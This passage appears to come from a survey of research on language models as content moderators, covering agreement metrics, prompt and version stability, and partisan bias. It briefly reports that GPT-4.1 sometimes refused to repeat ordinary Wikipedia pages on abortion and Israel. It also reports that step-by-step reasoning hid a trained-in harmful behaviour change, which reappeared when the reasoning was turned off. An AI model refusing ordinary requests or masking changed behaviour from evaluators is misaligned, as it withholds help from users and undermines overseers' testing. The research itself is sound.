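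Mazzoni and Failla's own subjects were two "System One" models, Jev and Laya. These read instructions in ordinary language, as a language model does, but return a choice with a probability and write no text. The researchers compared their performance with and without precedents, meaning the five most similar past cases along with their verdicts. The written rules and the possible answers stayed the same. These are Jev's scores for choosing exactly the right outcome:

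| Test | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|
| PluRule, test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |

The six communities include r/changemyview and r/israelpalestine, where political argument is common. Past verdicts seem to provide information about how moderators read a rule that is missing from the rule itself. Laya benefited much less from these precedents, and in the six communities it did slightly worse with them. Precedents can also pass on old inconsistencies and biases, as Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge.

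The choice of examples may explain why precedents brought gains while similar examples led to overflagging in Majumdar and colleagues' study. Majumdar's team retrieved ten posts for every kind of violation but only ten safe ones, whereas Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the nearest cases whatever their verdict. When they did this with a text-only version of ModerationBench, Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Some of that gain could come from how the benchmark was built, because its posts by organisations resemble one another and are all safe.

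Jev also reports its confidence, which a platform could use to send uncertain cases to a person. Mazzoni and Failla found that on ModerationBench, Jev was at least 80% confident about 72% of posts and right about 94% of those. On PluRule's test set, where the rules are local and disputed, it was that confident about 41% of comments, but only 68% of those verdicts matched the moderators' record. A platform therefore can't rely on confidence alone to find the cases that need a person.

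### How a high average hides weak agreement

ModerationBench's two annotators had a kappa of 0.813, which would usually count as strong agreement. If each annotator flagged posts at about the final rate, their kappa was only about 0.4 on the random posts, 0.4 on the posts Bluesky had labelled and 0.73 on the similar but unlabelled ones. Kappa can't be calculated for the organisations' posts, because neither annotator flagged any. The pooled figure is higher than the other three because it also reflects how well the annotators distinguished a university's announcements from posts Bluesky had already labelled, which is easy to do.

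Most of the annotators' disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. About 333 posts, a third of the already labelled set, had those labels. If more than half of the 163 disagreements in that set involved these posts, the annotators disagreed about roughly a quarter or more of them. A platform that quoted only the benchmark's average could honestly report strong agreement even if its moderators often disagreed about political insults.

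High overall agreement can also hide a model's disagreement with moderators on contested posts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are contested, and a model matches the moderator on 99% of the others but only half of the contested ones. Overall agreement is still 96.6%. If the model matched the moderator on none of the contested posts, the figure would fall only to about 94%. When Majumdar and colleagues varied the amount of policy in the prompt, about 95% of gemma4's decisions to flag or leave a random post stayed the same throughout. The rest were enough to change its flagging rate substantially, because it flagged so few posts to begin with.

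A tester has to score contested posts separately to learn about them. Tests that do this have found weak agreement. Alipour and colleagues found it on posts where humans disagreed with one another, and Chance and Chang measured kappas of −0.10 to 0.30 for reclaimed slurs. Neither result rules out good performance on ordinary posts.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model can agree with moderators more often than they agree with one another, although people often treat agreement between moderators as the upper limit. Suppose that 70% of a platform's many moderators would remove the ambiguous post "The Northern Party is a disease". Two moderators chosen at random would agree about it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always removed the post would always match the majority's decision, so it would agree with a randomly chosen moderator 70% of the time.

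A model's average agreement with individual moderators therefore cannot exceed the average share of moderators in the majority, which is usually higher than the rate at which two moderators agree. The two figures are equal when moderators are evenly split, since every verdict then matches half of them. A model that agrees with moderators more than they agree with one another may have learned to predict the majority view without being any better than they are at interpreting the policy. If the tester instead compares the model with a label settled by discussion, human disagreement sets no mathematical limit, although the model may still be unable to predict which side won an evenly balanced argument.

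The limit can also change. Moderators who disagree because they haven't seen the rest of a thread may agree once they see it, and a clearer rule can turn a 70–30 split into near unanimity. Low agreement partly reflects the current policy and the information moderators receive, and a platform that treats it as permanent has little reason to improve either.

A model that matches the human rate of agreement is still not interchangeable with a team of moderators. Suppose each of 100 moderators departs from the majority on 10% of posts, and each tends to do so on different kinds of posts. A user who loses an appeal to one of them might win with another. A single model may also depart from the majority on 10% of posts, but if its verdicts are stable, it will decide every similar post the same way, and an appeal to the same model will probably fail.

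## Whether verdicts change when the prompt is reworded or the model is updated

A single model treats similar posts alike only while its verdicts stay the same. On a working platform, staff edit the prompt's wording, and developers replace their models every few months. If the policy still means the same thing, neither change is a reason for a post to get a different verdict.

### Which edits should leave a verdict alone

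An edit to a prompt can be anything from a corrected comma to a new rule. On the imaginary platform, which bans comparing groups of people to animals, disease or filth, the main kinds look like this:

| Edit | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Compare to disease" becomes "liken to an illness" | No |
| Format or order | The paragraph becomes a list, or the exception moves to the top | No |
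| Added examples | The prompt gains three past decisions | Only where the examples settle something the rule left open |
| Change of rule | The sentence protecting party supporters disappears | Yes, for posts about supporters |

Examples are the hardest to classify because they can add to the policy without anyone having written a new rule.

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warned that small changes to capitalisation, punctuation or word order could reduce a model's accuracy from the best available to near chance. Recent results vary widely. In a study by He and colleagues, small models changed about a fifth of their predictions when only the order of the codebook changed, whereas in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, 95 to 96% of verdicts stayed the same when the amount of policy in the prompt changed.

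### How to score stability across paraphrases

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, adapted a method that social scientists use to check human coders. It treats each run or each wording as if it were a separate judge:

1. The researcher writes a baseline prompt and fixes the form of the answer, such as 0 or 1.
2. The model labels the same texts 30 times with that prompt. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs measures repeat consistency.
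3. A separate program paraphrases the prompt, producing ten variants at each of 25 settings. Low settings give close rewordings, and high ones can give nonsense.
4. The model labels the same texts with each variant. Alpha across the ten variants measures wording consistency at that setting.

Scores at the low settings matter most, because paraphrases produced at higher settings may be too garbled to state the same rule. Barrie and colleagues treat an alpha of 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability rather than a strict cutoff.

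They tried the method on twelve labelling tasks, most of them political, using GPT-3.5. The model gave repeatable labels on most tasks when the prompt stayed the same. But when the prompt was replaced with fairly close paraphrases, agreement on whether tweets supported or opposed Donald Trump quickly fell below 0.8 or swung up and down. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the scores are weak evidence of what a platform would see today. The method works with any model. The main analysis cost about $158, and using only 2% of the texts reproduced the basic pattern for most tasks.

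Low consistency scores can reflect formatting errors rather than changed verdicts. When GPT-3.5 sorted survey answers by political issue, much of the apparent instability came from outputs in the wrong format, and agreement rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues discarded them. The same filter barely helped when the model predicted a person's vote from a profile with the political details removed, so the instability there came from the task itself. A moderation program that cannot parse "Remove, because..." might likewise record a changed verdict when only the format had changed.

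### Two paraphrases of the invented policy

Here are two rewordings of the imaginary platform's policy, including its lines on party supporters and criticism of policies:

- **Version A:** "Take down any post that likens a group of people to animals, an illness or dirt. People who support a political party are a group. Criticism of policies is allowed."
- **Version B:** "Users may criticise policies. They may not describe any group of people, including a political party's supporters, as animals, disease or filth. Moderators remove posts that do."

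The verdict most likely to change is the one on the ambiguous post, "The Northern Party is a disease", because none of the versions settles whether an attack on a party is an attack on its supporters. Version A emphasises people who support a party, which might make the rule seem less applicable to the party itself. Version B includes "political party" in the ban, which might make the rule seem more applicable.

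Suppose that version A cuts the odds of removal by about a third for every post and version B raises them by about half. These invented figures show the model's probability of removing each post:

| Post | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northern Party voters are a disease" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| "Southern Party voters are a disease" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| "The Northern Party's border policy is a disease" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
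| "The Northern Party is a disease" | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

If the model always picks the likelier verdict, only the last post's verdict changes. The rewordings shift the model's leaning equally on all four posts, but the other three start too far from the dividing line between verdicts to cross it.

The choice of posts also affects both scores. Across these four posts, the flip rate is 25% and alpha is 0.66, below the 0.8 guide. If the tester adds 96 harmless posts that the model keeps under every wording, the flip rate falls to 1% and alpha rises to 0.87, even though the model is no steadier on the contested post.

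### When the definition itself changes

Changing the definition of hate speech in a prompt is a different test from paraphrasing the prompt, because some verdicts should change with the definition. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, had two small, older models judge 3,728 test sentences under each of seven definitions, including ones modelled on Meta's policy, Reddit's policy and Croatian criminal law.

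Llama 3's accuracy stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. It made 597 errors under the Croatian definition and 603 under a restrictive one that required explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or negative judgement. But under the Croatian definition it wrongly flagged 120 more harmless sentences and missed 126 fewer hateful ones, so at least 246 verdicts (6.6%) must have differed between the two prompts.

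The Croatian definition also had opposite effects on the two models. Dragomir's counts imply that Llama 3 flagged more sentences under it than under any other definition, while Qwen 2.5 flagged fewer. A policy writer who concluded from Llama 3's results that legal language makes moderation stricter would see the opposite after switching to Qwen 2.5.

Some failures persisted under every definition. When a sentence quoted hate speech in order to condemn it, Llama was right only 3% of the time under the basic definition and 34% under the best one, Reddit's. This is a serious weakness for political discussion, where people often quote opponents to criticise them. Dragomir's study, a bachelor's thesis, used the same answer key for all seven definitions, so some recorded errors may be correct applications of a narrower or broader rule.

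*Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, another bachelor's thesis (Santos, 2026), reports that adding a definition made Llama 3's verdicts less repeatable. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Santos simulated 50 verdicts per sentence from the model's stored probabilities instead of rerunning the model, and first adjusted those probabilities to correct for overconfidence. The adjustment flattened the probabilities most for the prompts with definitions, and flatter probabilities make the simulated verdicts change more often. When Santos applied the same adjustment to all the prompts, the model's average uncertainty was similar with and without a definition.

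### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable next piece of text. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the probabilities can still differ slightly from run to run.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does vast numbers of such additions in parallel, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling.

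Barrie and colleagues list further causes, including shortcuts that speed up text generation and, in some models, variation in which part of the network processes a piece of text. These differences are usually tiny. They won't change the verdict on a post with a 97% probability of removal, but they can change it for a post almost exactly at 50%.

A platform that runs its own model can reduce the problem by using higher numerical precision or by keeping the grouping of requests fixed, as Santos did. A customer of a hosted model usually controls neither, so it has to measure how consistently the model repeats its verdicts, even at temperature zero. That measurement is also the baseline for any comparison between versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls it a null test, in which the tester compares a model with itself to see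 how much apparent change comes from noise.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the best-known early demonstration of version drift. They put identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the temperature at 0.1. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Measure | March | June |
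|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that worked once extra text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the opinion questions after the update, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the change. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

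*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, argued that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers had inferred. The June model had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, so the code did not run as delivered. All the numbers in the original maths test were prime, so the March model scored well because it nearly always guessed "prime", and the June model scored badly because it nearly always guessed "composite".

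Chen and colleagues' later version answers part of this objection. With the extra text removed, it finds that the code had improved. It also adds 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. But many of those composites had obvious factors such as 2 or 5. The reply had used only numbers without small factors and found all four models equally poor. The March model may have been better at spotting easy composites without being able to properly test whether a harder number was prime.

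For a platform, this objection separates a fault that engineers can fix from one they can't. If a new model writes "Verdict: remove" where the old one wrote "1", engineers can update the software to read both. If the new model keeps posts that the old one removed, users face a different rule, even if a better prompt could still produce the old verdict.

### Newer models that judge more strictly or leniently

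The largest recent comparison covers reviews of scientific papers, not political speech. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the conference's own form. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60.

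Rewording the prompt had less effect than changing the model version. Guo removed a sentence about strictness, told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, and replaced the general instructions of one company's software. None of these changes shifted the share of papers a model accepted by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers.

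The newer models mostly changed the threshold for acceptance and kept the papers in a similar order. On 57 submissions, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance shares differed by 44 points. Nearly every rating was a 2 or a 3 on a four-point scale, and the threshold fell between the two, so a modest increase in severity could change many papers from accepted to rejected. Most social media posts are far from the threshold, and a similar change in severity would probably flip far fewer of them. Contested posts are more like Guo's papers in being close to the threshold.

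Human reviewers gave acceptable ratings in 31% of their reviews of Guo's main sample, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for the newer Opus 5.5, so the stricter model was not simply more accurate. Opus 5.5 listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper as Opus 4.6. A third model rated 83% of them as supported by the papers' text, compared with 87% of the older model's. Much of the shift came from the number of faults listed. A new moderation model might similarly flag more implied insults without misreading the posts.

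Model updates also don't all shift verdicts in the same direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that one newer GPT model judged more harshly than its predecessor, while DeepSeek's more capable v4-pro was more lenient than v4-flash. OpenAI's models rated few papers acceptable in any version. A platform therefore can't assume that a better model will be stricter, and it can't correct for the change without measuring it.

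### An unchanged average in Grok

An average can also hide a change that affects political groups differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested how assistants answer users, not how they moderate posts. Scripted users revealed their political views in conversation, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Other models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

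Timoneda compared xAI's Grok 3, queried in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, queried in July, scoring more liberal answers higher. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, and its answers averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer moved towards liberals, and its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 at the three stages of questioning. It still moved towards conservatives, and its answers to strong conservatives averaged 0.83.

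With refusals counted as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, a small difference that hides most of the change in the group averages. Some of those group averages are based on few answers, because Grok 3 usually refused until the user had pressed it twice. The February conversations also took place before the study's plan was registered, and nobody can repeat them now that Grok 3 is unavailable. A moderation model's overall removal rate could likewise stay steady while its removal rate for one side's posts changed.

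### Direct evidence on moderation is scarce

Few published studies compare versions of a model on moderation verdicts while holding a written policy fixed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat them every two weeks, and counted the refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. None of the systems received a platform's policy.

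In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for most of its refusals, so the difference is not a clean measure of a change in content rules. Refusal rates also changed under the same model name. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues collected only about ten pages per topic, so the rise amounts to roughly four pages.

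To examine a rise in refusals about abortion, researchers tested GPT-4.1 100 times on each of several pages. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular checks. When a model refuses a page only some of the time, comparing a single check before an update with a single check after it could make chance variation look like a policy change.

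The moderation endpoint stayed constant between publicly announced updates, but its flag changed at some point on 92 pages, about 3% of the total. Most of those changes probably came from an update. The endpoint typically flagged only about 75 pages, so changing a small percentage of verdicts can still make a large change in which pages a system flags.

### Fixed versions, open weights and votes

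The simplest way to guard against changes from model updates is to keep using the same version. Some developers offer dated snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model that customers can request by name. If a customer doesn't use one, the developer may change the model without changing its name. Kaplan cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

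A platform that relies on a hosted model can postpone a switch to a newer version but can't avoid it, because providers eventually retire old snapshots. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI maintained snapshots for only a few months. By Guo's count, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. Chance and Chang also note the retirement of Perspective, a moderation tool that many platforms used.

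Open weights give a platform more control because it can keep its own copy of the model for as long as it has machines to run it. The loss in quality may be small. On ModerationBench's random posts, the open model gemma4 had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 3.5, and their scores were nearly the same on the other sets. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, gemma4 processed about 49 posts with images a minute. At that speed, a platform would need about 15 copies running continuously to handle a million such posts a day. The platform would also have to keep the prompt, software and numerical settings fixed, since changing any of them can affect borderline verdicts.

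Keeping a model frozen also causes a problem, because political language keeps changing. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that a moderation model can become less effective as harmful behaviour changes. For example, a model from 2026 may not recognise an insult that becomes popular in 2027. The platform could add the insult to its written policy, but it may eventually need a model that understands the newer language.

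*Case as Judge* proposes a system that finds similar past cases and counts the recorded label of each sufficiently similar one as a vote. Staff implement a new policy by changing the labels, while the underlying model stays fixed. This avoids verdict changes caused by rewording a prompt, but someone has to relabel the affected cases consistently, and an unprecedented post may have no good match.

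Voting can also make verdicts less dependent on the prompt's wording. A platform can ask the model about a post using five paraphrases of the policy and follow the majority. Suppose 80% of all reasonable paraphrases would lead to removal. Two paraphrases chosen at random would give different verdicts 32% of the time, while the majority verdicts from two separate sets of five would differ only 11% of the time. If just 52% of paraphrases would lead to removal, both figures are about 50%. Voting therefore helps least with the most contested posts, though the platform can at least treat a three-to-two vote as a sign that the verdict depends on the wording. Voting also costs about five times as much, and a model update could change all five votes at once.

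### Testing a new model before the switch

Software engineers run regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. To do the same for moderation, a platform would give the old and new models the same posts, policy and prompt, then examine every verdict that changed. It would also run each model more than once to see how many more verdicts change after the update than when the same model is rerun. Checking whether that difference is statistically significant requires a separate calculation.

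*Who Drifted* (2026) describes a useful form of this test, which uses an anchor set of items whose human labels never change. If a platform's removal rate rises, users may be posting more abuse or the model may have become stricter. New posts can't affect the anchor set, so a change in the model's verdicts on it suggests that the model has changed.

A platform has to test the model in the same configuration it uses for moderation. Kaplan trained small models on subtly harmful advice and found that step-by-step reasoning could hide the resulting change in behaviour, which reappeared when the reasoning was off. The experiment wasn't about moderation, but a platform that tests a model with long reasoning and then shortens the reasoning to save money is no longer using the configuration it tested. Kaplan also found that a single overall score missed changes concentrated in particular areas, which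 is another reason to score contested posts separately.

### Corrections and moved lines

A changed verdict may be an improvement. To find out, a tester needs some anchor posts on which people agree about how the policy applies and others on which they don't. Suppose an update produces these changes on an anchor set of 300 posts:

| Posts (100 of each) | Keep becomes remove | Remove becomes keep |
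|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 12 | 3 |
| Clearly allowed | 2 | 9 |
| Contested | 24 | 2 |

On the clear posts, the new model corrects 21 errors and introduces 5, which is a good reason to adopt it. The contested posts have no agreed answer, so the platform can't count changed verdicts on them as corrections. Almost all of those changes are from keeping a post to removing it, which means the new model enforces the policy more strictly on contested posts.

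If the new model ranks the contested posts in much the same order as the old one, the platform may be able to restore the old verdicts by requiring a higher probability to remove a post. If the order has changed, no single threshold will restore them, and policy staff need to read the affected posts. If staff prefer the new verdicts, the platform should tell users, as it would about any other change to the rules.

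Sometimes verdicts change after an update because the new model follows a sentence in the policy that the old one ignored. If the old model ignored the imaginary platform's protection for party supporters, a better one would start removing many posts that had stayed up. The platform can check whether that sentence caused the change by deleting it and running the new model again, since a steerable model would then stop removing those posts.

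## Whether models treat left-wing and right-wing speech alike

A model can keep its verdicts steady through every rewording and update and still be harder on one party than on the other. People who suspect this may be complaining about unequal treatment or unequal outcomes, and either can happen without the other. Treatment is unequal when the model gives different verdicts on a mirrored pair, such as the two posts comparing Northern and Southern Party voters to a disease. Outcomes are unequal when one side has a larger share of its posts removed.

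### How equal treatment leads to unequal losses

Suppose a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts, whichever party the author supports. Northern Party supporters break the rules in 4% of their posts and Southern Party supporters in 2%. This is what happens to 10,000 posts from each side:

| | Northern supporters | Southern supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 200 |
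| Violations removed | 320 | 160 |
| Harmless posts removed | 96 | 98 |
| All posts removed | 416 (4.2%) | 258 (2.6%) |

Although the model's error rates are the same for both sides, each side could complain about the results. The model removes 1.6 times as many posts from Northern supporters as from Southern supporters, but 38% of its removals of Southern supporters' posts are mistakes, compared with 23% for Northern supporters.

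Equal losses can also hide unequal treatment. If the platform adjusted the model until both sides lost 4.2% of their posts, but the model caught no more Southern violations, it would remove 256 harmless Southern posts instead of 98. Removal counts therefore can't show whether a model is fair. An auditor needs either the error rates for each side, which depend on trustworthy labels, or a test that changes only the side.

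The best-known real example is Twitter's enforcement in 2020 and 2021, before platforms began giving written policies to language models. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020 before the US election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, but the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

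The researchers conclude that a politically neutral rule against misinformation could have produced a gap like this. They don't claim that it did, and they say their analysis can't rule out bias at Twitter. They add that the users they studied don't represent Americans in general, and that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

### Whether the labels are slanted

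This argument depends on who decides which sites are low-quality. If fact-checkers lean left, the apparent difference in behaviour could reflect their politics. Mosleh and colleagues therefore collected ratings of 60 news sites from eight professional fact-checkers and from politically balanced groups of laypeople. Both sets of ratings gave roughly the same four-to-one difference.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested the objection again using Community Notes, the system through which users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Republicans had written 60% of the posts for which users proposed notes, but 70% of the posts whose notes were rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. If the imbalance came from Democratic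 contributors targeting Republicans, the requirement for agreement should have reduced it, but it grew. Democrats also posted more than Republicans in a random sample, so the number of posts doesn't explain the gap.

This is good evidence that biased raters didn't produce the whole difference, although contributors still choose which posts to examine. Even with balanced raters, the choice of rule remains political. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. A rule against incivility might therefore remove more posts by liberals, while a rule against misinformation might remove more by conservatives. The toxicity finding depends on one classifier, however,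 and Fasching and Lelkes found that such systems score the same sentences very differently.

Language models can introduce bias when a platform uses them to estimate how often each side breaks its rules. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared labels for comments on German parties' TikTok videos. All four language models labelled comments as anti-immigrant more often under videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU (25–38% of comments) than under those from the far-right AfD (22–30%). In a set of 5,000 comments labelled by crowd workers, the rate was 19–26% for every party and no higher for the CDU/CSU than for the AfD. An audit based on the models' labels would therefore have reached a different conclusion about which party's audience broke a rule against such content most often. The models' labels may partly reflect the subject of the videos, since CDU/CSU videos often concerned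 migration policy.

### One set of statements under four Austrian party labels

An experiment can avoid the problem of base rates by showing a model the same text under different party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did this by repeating a 2018 study of human coders by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer. They used 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. Each statement appeared once without a party name and once with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The model had to say whether the statement was positive or negative about immigration, or neutral or unclear.

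The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are all old models now. They set the temperature to zero, ran every statement ten times under each of the five conditions, and took the majority answer. The table shows the average change from the version without a cue, in percentage points, next to the result for the ten human coders.

| Party cue | Models: "positive" | Models: "negative" | Human coders |
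|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 | More positive |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 | No clear effect |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | No clear effect |
| FPÖ (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 | More negative |

The ÖVP's effect was statistically clear only when the analysis accounted for differences between the statements.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party cues affect models more than people. In one version of their analysis, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 45.6 points for the models and 22 points for the human coders. The 45.6 is larger than the 13.9 in the table because it describes a mid-range statement. Their published coefficients imply that the models would call such a statement neutral about 77% of the time without the label, so the label can change the answer more than it can for a statement plainly for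 or against immigration.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between models and people. The statistical method measures a label's effect relative to the unexplained variation in the answers. Answers from ten people vary more than those from a model run at temperature zero, whose ten runs count as a single vote, so the same change in judgement would look larger in the model. The result for the centre-left SPÖ is harder to explain this way, because its label clearly changed the models' answers but had an estimated effect of zero on the human coders.

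The models still gave different labels to the same words from different parties when the question was repeated. Most models' answers were consistent across the ten runs, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for most and close to 1 for the two Llama models. A platform that measured only repeat consistency would therefore have rated them highly.

These labels describe a position on immigration, not whether a post breaks a rule. Some of the shift may be sensible, since a promise of "modern and objective" policy is vague and the party's record gives a clue about what it means. But a moderator checking whether the sentence insults anyone would have no such reason to read it differently depending on the party.

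### Tests with other names and identities

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the stated nationality of a statement's source. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, each presented with ten different descriptions of its source. When the source was hidden, average agreement was nearly always above 90%. Agreement fell for all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". It fell most for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations.

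Two models seem to have marked political statements down for not fitting their supposed author. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a defence of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the text was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was given as "a person from the USA". These were not moderation decisions, but a moderation model that made the same mistake would be stricter with people who depart from what their group usually says.

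In a newer experiment, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed identifying names. They then presented each post both without an author and under each leader's name. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, played 791 invented people and rated the posts from −1 (reject) to +1 (support).

Adding the name of Pedro Sánchez, the centre-left prime minister, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the centre-right opposition leader, lowered average support by 0.10. Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party VOX, lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least and right-wing personas penalised Feijóo least, although the prompt for judging posts never stated a persona's ideology.

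These numbers show that, given a name, the model draws on opinions from its training data, which can be out of date. The personas' order of preference matched Spanish opinion surveys up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, but from 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents. The numbers don't show how the model would moderate, because it was imitating a divided public.

Yeste and colleagues also cite an audit by Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) that had 1.9 billion data points and varied only the name of the person or group. It found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

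Two other tests are closer to moderation because the model had to decide whether something belonged in a prohibited category. Huff and Lucas described hypothetical attacks to language models in a working paper cited in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The models were more likely to call an attack terrorism when the attacker was Muslim or right-wing than when the attacker was Christian or left-wing. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' hate speech verdicts changed when texts included clues to the speaker's ethnicity. Writing a text in a dialect changed more verdicts than stating the speaker's identity. Larger models changed their verdicts less.

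In these tests, swapping an identity often changes how a model judges the same words. There is much less evidence on how often this happens when a current model is given a platform's full policy and must decide whether to remove a post.

### Models told to be left-wing or right-wing

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave models a political identity instead of changing the speaker's. They had six models answer the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey, as each of 200,000 personas (short descriptions of invented people). For each model, they selected sets of 400 personas with the most extreme results and asked the model to judge possible hate speech in those roles.

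Giving Llama 3.1 70B a political persona hardly changed its overall accuracy. On 10,000 general examples, it was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But the share of texts it flagged ranged from 31.5% to 36.7%, depending on the persona's corner of the political compass.

The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of these posts as hateful, so a perfect model would flag every one. These are the percentages that two sizes of the same model flagged:

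| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Communists | 65.0 | 43.0 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
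| Conservatives | 56.2 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 61.6 |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller Llama model flagged more attacks on everyone. The larger one flagged more attacks on the left with left-wing personas and more attacks on the right with right-wing personas. Qwen2.5-32B, from another developer, showed the same pattern. Civelli and colleagues suggest that this effect grows with model size, but only the two Llama models allow a comparison within one family.

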